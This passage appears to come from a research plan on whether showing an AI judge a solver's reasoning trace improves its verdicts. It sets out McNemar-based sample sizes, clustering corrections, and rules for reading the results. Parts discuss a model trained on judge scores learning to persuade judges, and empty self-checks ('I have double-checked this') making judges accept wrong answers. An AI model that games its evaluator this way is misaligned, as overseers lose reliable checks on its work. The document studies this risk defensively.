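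Each solution gets one verdict without the trace and one with it. McNemar's test compares the number of verdicts that change from wrong to right when the trace is added with the number that change from right to wrong. It leaves out verdicts that stay the same.

Suppose the trace fixes 12% of verdicts and spoils 8%, for a net gain of 4 percentage points. Among 1,000 verdicts, 120 are fixed and 80 spoiled, so the test statistic is (120 − 80) ÷ √(120 + 80) = 2.83. If the trace had no net effect, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.5% of the time. Among 300 verdicts, the same rates give 36 fixed and 24 spoiled, a statistic of 1.55, and a probability of about 12%, so a study of that size would probably report no effect.

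A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. The test then detects a real effect of the expected size four times in five, and raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. With d for the share of verdicts that change and g for the net gain, the required number is approximately:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² ÷ g²

Here d is 0.20 and g is 0.04, which gives about 980 independent verdict pairs. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for the statistics program, sets out the underlying method. The answer depends heavily on both quantities:

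| Fixed | Spoiled | Net gain | Verdict pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 4 points | about 390 |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | about 980 |
| 22% | 18% | 4 points | about 1,960 |
| 11% | 9% | 2 points | about 3,920 |

A change in 20% of verdicts is a reasonable guess but could be too low. In 34.0% of all cases on Natural Questions, Tu and colleagues' traces led Qwen3-8B to accept a wrong answer that it had previously rejected.

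Sample-size calculators can mislead here because many assume that the two conditions use different items. Multiplying a calculator's figure for one group by 1 minus the correlation between the conditions can give too few items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example comparing accuracies of 65% and 60%. The comparison needs 1,028 items, but this shortcut gives 515 with three common tools.

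The version of McNemar's test can also matter. With 200 changed verdicts the choice makes little difference, but with 20 it could decide whether the result counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the plain version used above or a "mid-p" version. They advise against the "exact" version and the one with a continuity correction because both miss too many real effects. The free Python library *evalci* uses these two versions, according to Chandrahas (2026).

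### Adjusting for several solutions to one question

The figure of 980 assumes that the verdicts are independent. Two solutions to the same question share its difficulty and often much of their working, so if the trace helps with one, it may well help with the other. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of solutions per question, and r is the correlation between the trace's effects on two solutions to the same question. The effect is +1 for a fixed verdict, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 for no change. If r is 0.2, the requirements are:

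| Solutions per question | Design effect | Verdict pairs needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 980 | 980 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1,180 | 590 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1,570 | 390 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2,350 | 290 |

Judging eight solutions per question requires half as many questions as judging two, but twice as many verdicts. It is cheaper if good questions are the main expense, and more expensive if reading long traces is.

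With one correct and one wrong solution per question, r could be negative. A trace that makes the judge more trusting tends to improve its verdict on the correct solution and worsen its verdict on the wrong one, and these effects cancel. Planning on a negative r would be risky, and a pilot may not estimate r reliably. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate such correlations well. A cautious team would assume an r of 0.2 or 0.3.

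The analysis also needs to be adjusted for grouped answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a health study with the same statistical problem, does this with a version of McNemar's test. Here, the test takes the number of fixed verdicts minus the number of spoiled ones for each question and divides the difference by the question's number of solutions. It then squares the sum of these values and divides by the sum of their squares. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

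Suppose the 120 fixed and 80 spoiled verdicts come from 500 questions with two solutions each, and often occur together:

| Changes on a question | Questions | Value for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed | 35 | +1 |
| One fixed | 45 | +0.5 |
| One fixed, one spoiled | 5 | 0 |
| One spoiled | 25 | −0.5 |
| Two spoiled | 25 | −1 |
| None | 365 | 0 |

The values add up to 20 and their squares add up to 77.5, so the adjusted statistic is 20² ÷ 77.5 = 5.2. The unadjusted statistic on the same scale is 2.83², or 8.0. The result is still significant, but the adjustment raises the probability of getting one this lopsided by chance from 0.5% to 2.3%.

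*evalci* can make a similar correction by repeatedly redrawing whole questions from the data and recalculating the gain. If several questions share a passage of text, the passage is the unit to redraw. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the margin of error.

Adding more questions is better than asking the judge for the same verdict many times, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated verdicts on an item from one benchmark gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

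### Varying the judge, the task and the training

A result for one judge and one writer may well not hold for another pair. The team should include judges that are weaker than the writer, about equal to it and stronger, ranked by how many of the test questions each can solve. An overall ranking of models isn't enough, since a judge good at math may know few of the facts needed for a history question. If the earlier argument is right, judges in the middle will gain most.

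The tasks should differ in what the judge can check. Factorizations are a useful control because the judge can test them directly. The trace is more likely to help on competition problems with numerical answers. Factual questions should be tested both with and without access to a reference source, since a trace may help the judge decide what to look up.

To study training, the team needs three versions of one small open model: the original, one trained on final answers only, and one trained on final answers plus the judge's trace score. Everything else about the training should be the same, and each kind should be run several times because results vary by chance. Training also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so the fairest comparison is how often the judge accepts each version's trace on questions where all three gave the same wrong answer. A second judge, not used in training,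 should also score these traces to show whether the model has learned to persuade judges in general or only the first one.

Comparing two gains takes more data than measuring one. Detecting a 4-point difference between the gains in two settings, such as math and factual recall, requires about 1,950 independent verdict pairs in each setting if 20% of verdicts change. A small team should study one of these variables properly and treat the others as exploratory.

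### Open-ended work

For essays and research proposals, the judge's scores can be checked against expert opinion or a later outcome. For each task, the team can collect two finished drafts from the same model and ask several experts which is better. The experts should not see the traces or the judge's scores. The AI judge then chooses between the drafts twice, once from the drafts alone and once with the traces, and the team counts how often each choice matches the experts' majority.

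The judges with and without the traces should still get equal computation. The judge that doesn't see the traces could use its computation to list each draft's weaknesses or check the draft's sources.

Several ratings make the target for a pair of drafts more reliable, but they don't replace additional tasks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlation between ratings on the same task. At a correlation of 0.05, 19 ratings estimate an overall average as precisely as 10 independent ones would, and at 0.1, no number of ratings is enough. In the paper's own data, from a site where people compare chatbots, the correlation was negligible, and the main obstacle was that the differences between models were small. The same could happen here if the two drafts are nearly equal, so the team should include some pairs with a clear difference in quality.

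Later outcomes, such as whether a proposed experiment worked or a business plan kept to its budget, are less subjective, but they take longer to arrive and depend partly on luck. Researchers must not use the judge's scores to choose which proposals go ahead. If a laboratory runs only the high-scoring proposals, nobody learns how the others would have turned out. Choosing at random avoids this, at least for experiments cheap enough to run.

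### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

With this many conditions, some comparison will probably favour the trace by chance, so the team should name one main comparison before it collects any verdicts. The best choice is scoring the answer with its trace against scoring the answer alone, with reasoned verdicts and equal output budgets. The remaining comparisons need a stricter threshold. If there are six, dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the sample needed for each from about 980 independent verdict pairs to about 1,510.

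The team also has to set the smallest gain that would matter, say 4 points, and a rule for handling unreadable verdicts. Even a minor rule of this kind can shift a result. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, majority vote was right on 38 of 41 problems (92.7%), but on 37 of 39 (94.9%) when the analysis included only problems with at least five readable answers.

In the table, "gain" means the change in balanced accuracy in the main comparison, and the interval is the range of gains consistent with the data. The team would use a 95% interval to decide whether there is a gain and a 90% interval to rule out a useful one. If the true gain is zero, 980 independent verdict pairs should usually be enough to rule out a gain of 4 points. Ruling out a gain of 2 points would take about 3,100 pairs.

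| Result | Effect on the claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above zero, and swapped traces remove the gain | Supports | The judge learns something from this solution's own working |
| The gain remains after removing reported checks but not after removing calculations | Supports | The judge benefits from work it can redo |
| The trace improves immediate verdicts but not reasoned ones | Limits | The trace mostly replaces reasoning the judge could do itself |
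| The trace wins with equal output but not with equal total tokens | Limits | The judge could use the same computation equally well without the trace |
| Swapped traces help as much as the original ones | Limits | The judge uses traces as help with the question, not as evidence about the answer |
| The gain appears only for some judges or tasks | Limits | The claim holds only in those settings |
| The gain disappears after the writer trains on trace scores | Limits | The score may work for evaluation but not as a reward |
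| Raw agreement with the key rises on the natural sample, but balanced accuracy doesn't | Doesn't support | The judge has probably become more trusting |
| Neutral text gives the same gain | Doesn't support | The content of the trace isn't responsible |
| The whole interval is below 4 points | Refutes a useful gain in this setting | Any benefit is too small to matter, or the trace does harm |
| The interval includes both zero and 4 points | Undecided | The study was too small |

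The plan should test empty self-checks separately, because they can do harm even when the trace is useful overall. A judge might gain 5 points from reading traces and still accept more wrong answers when the team adds "I have double-checked this" to them. Its scores might then be good enough to choose among solutions but not to serve as a training reward.
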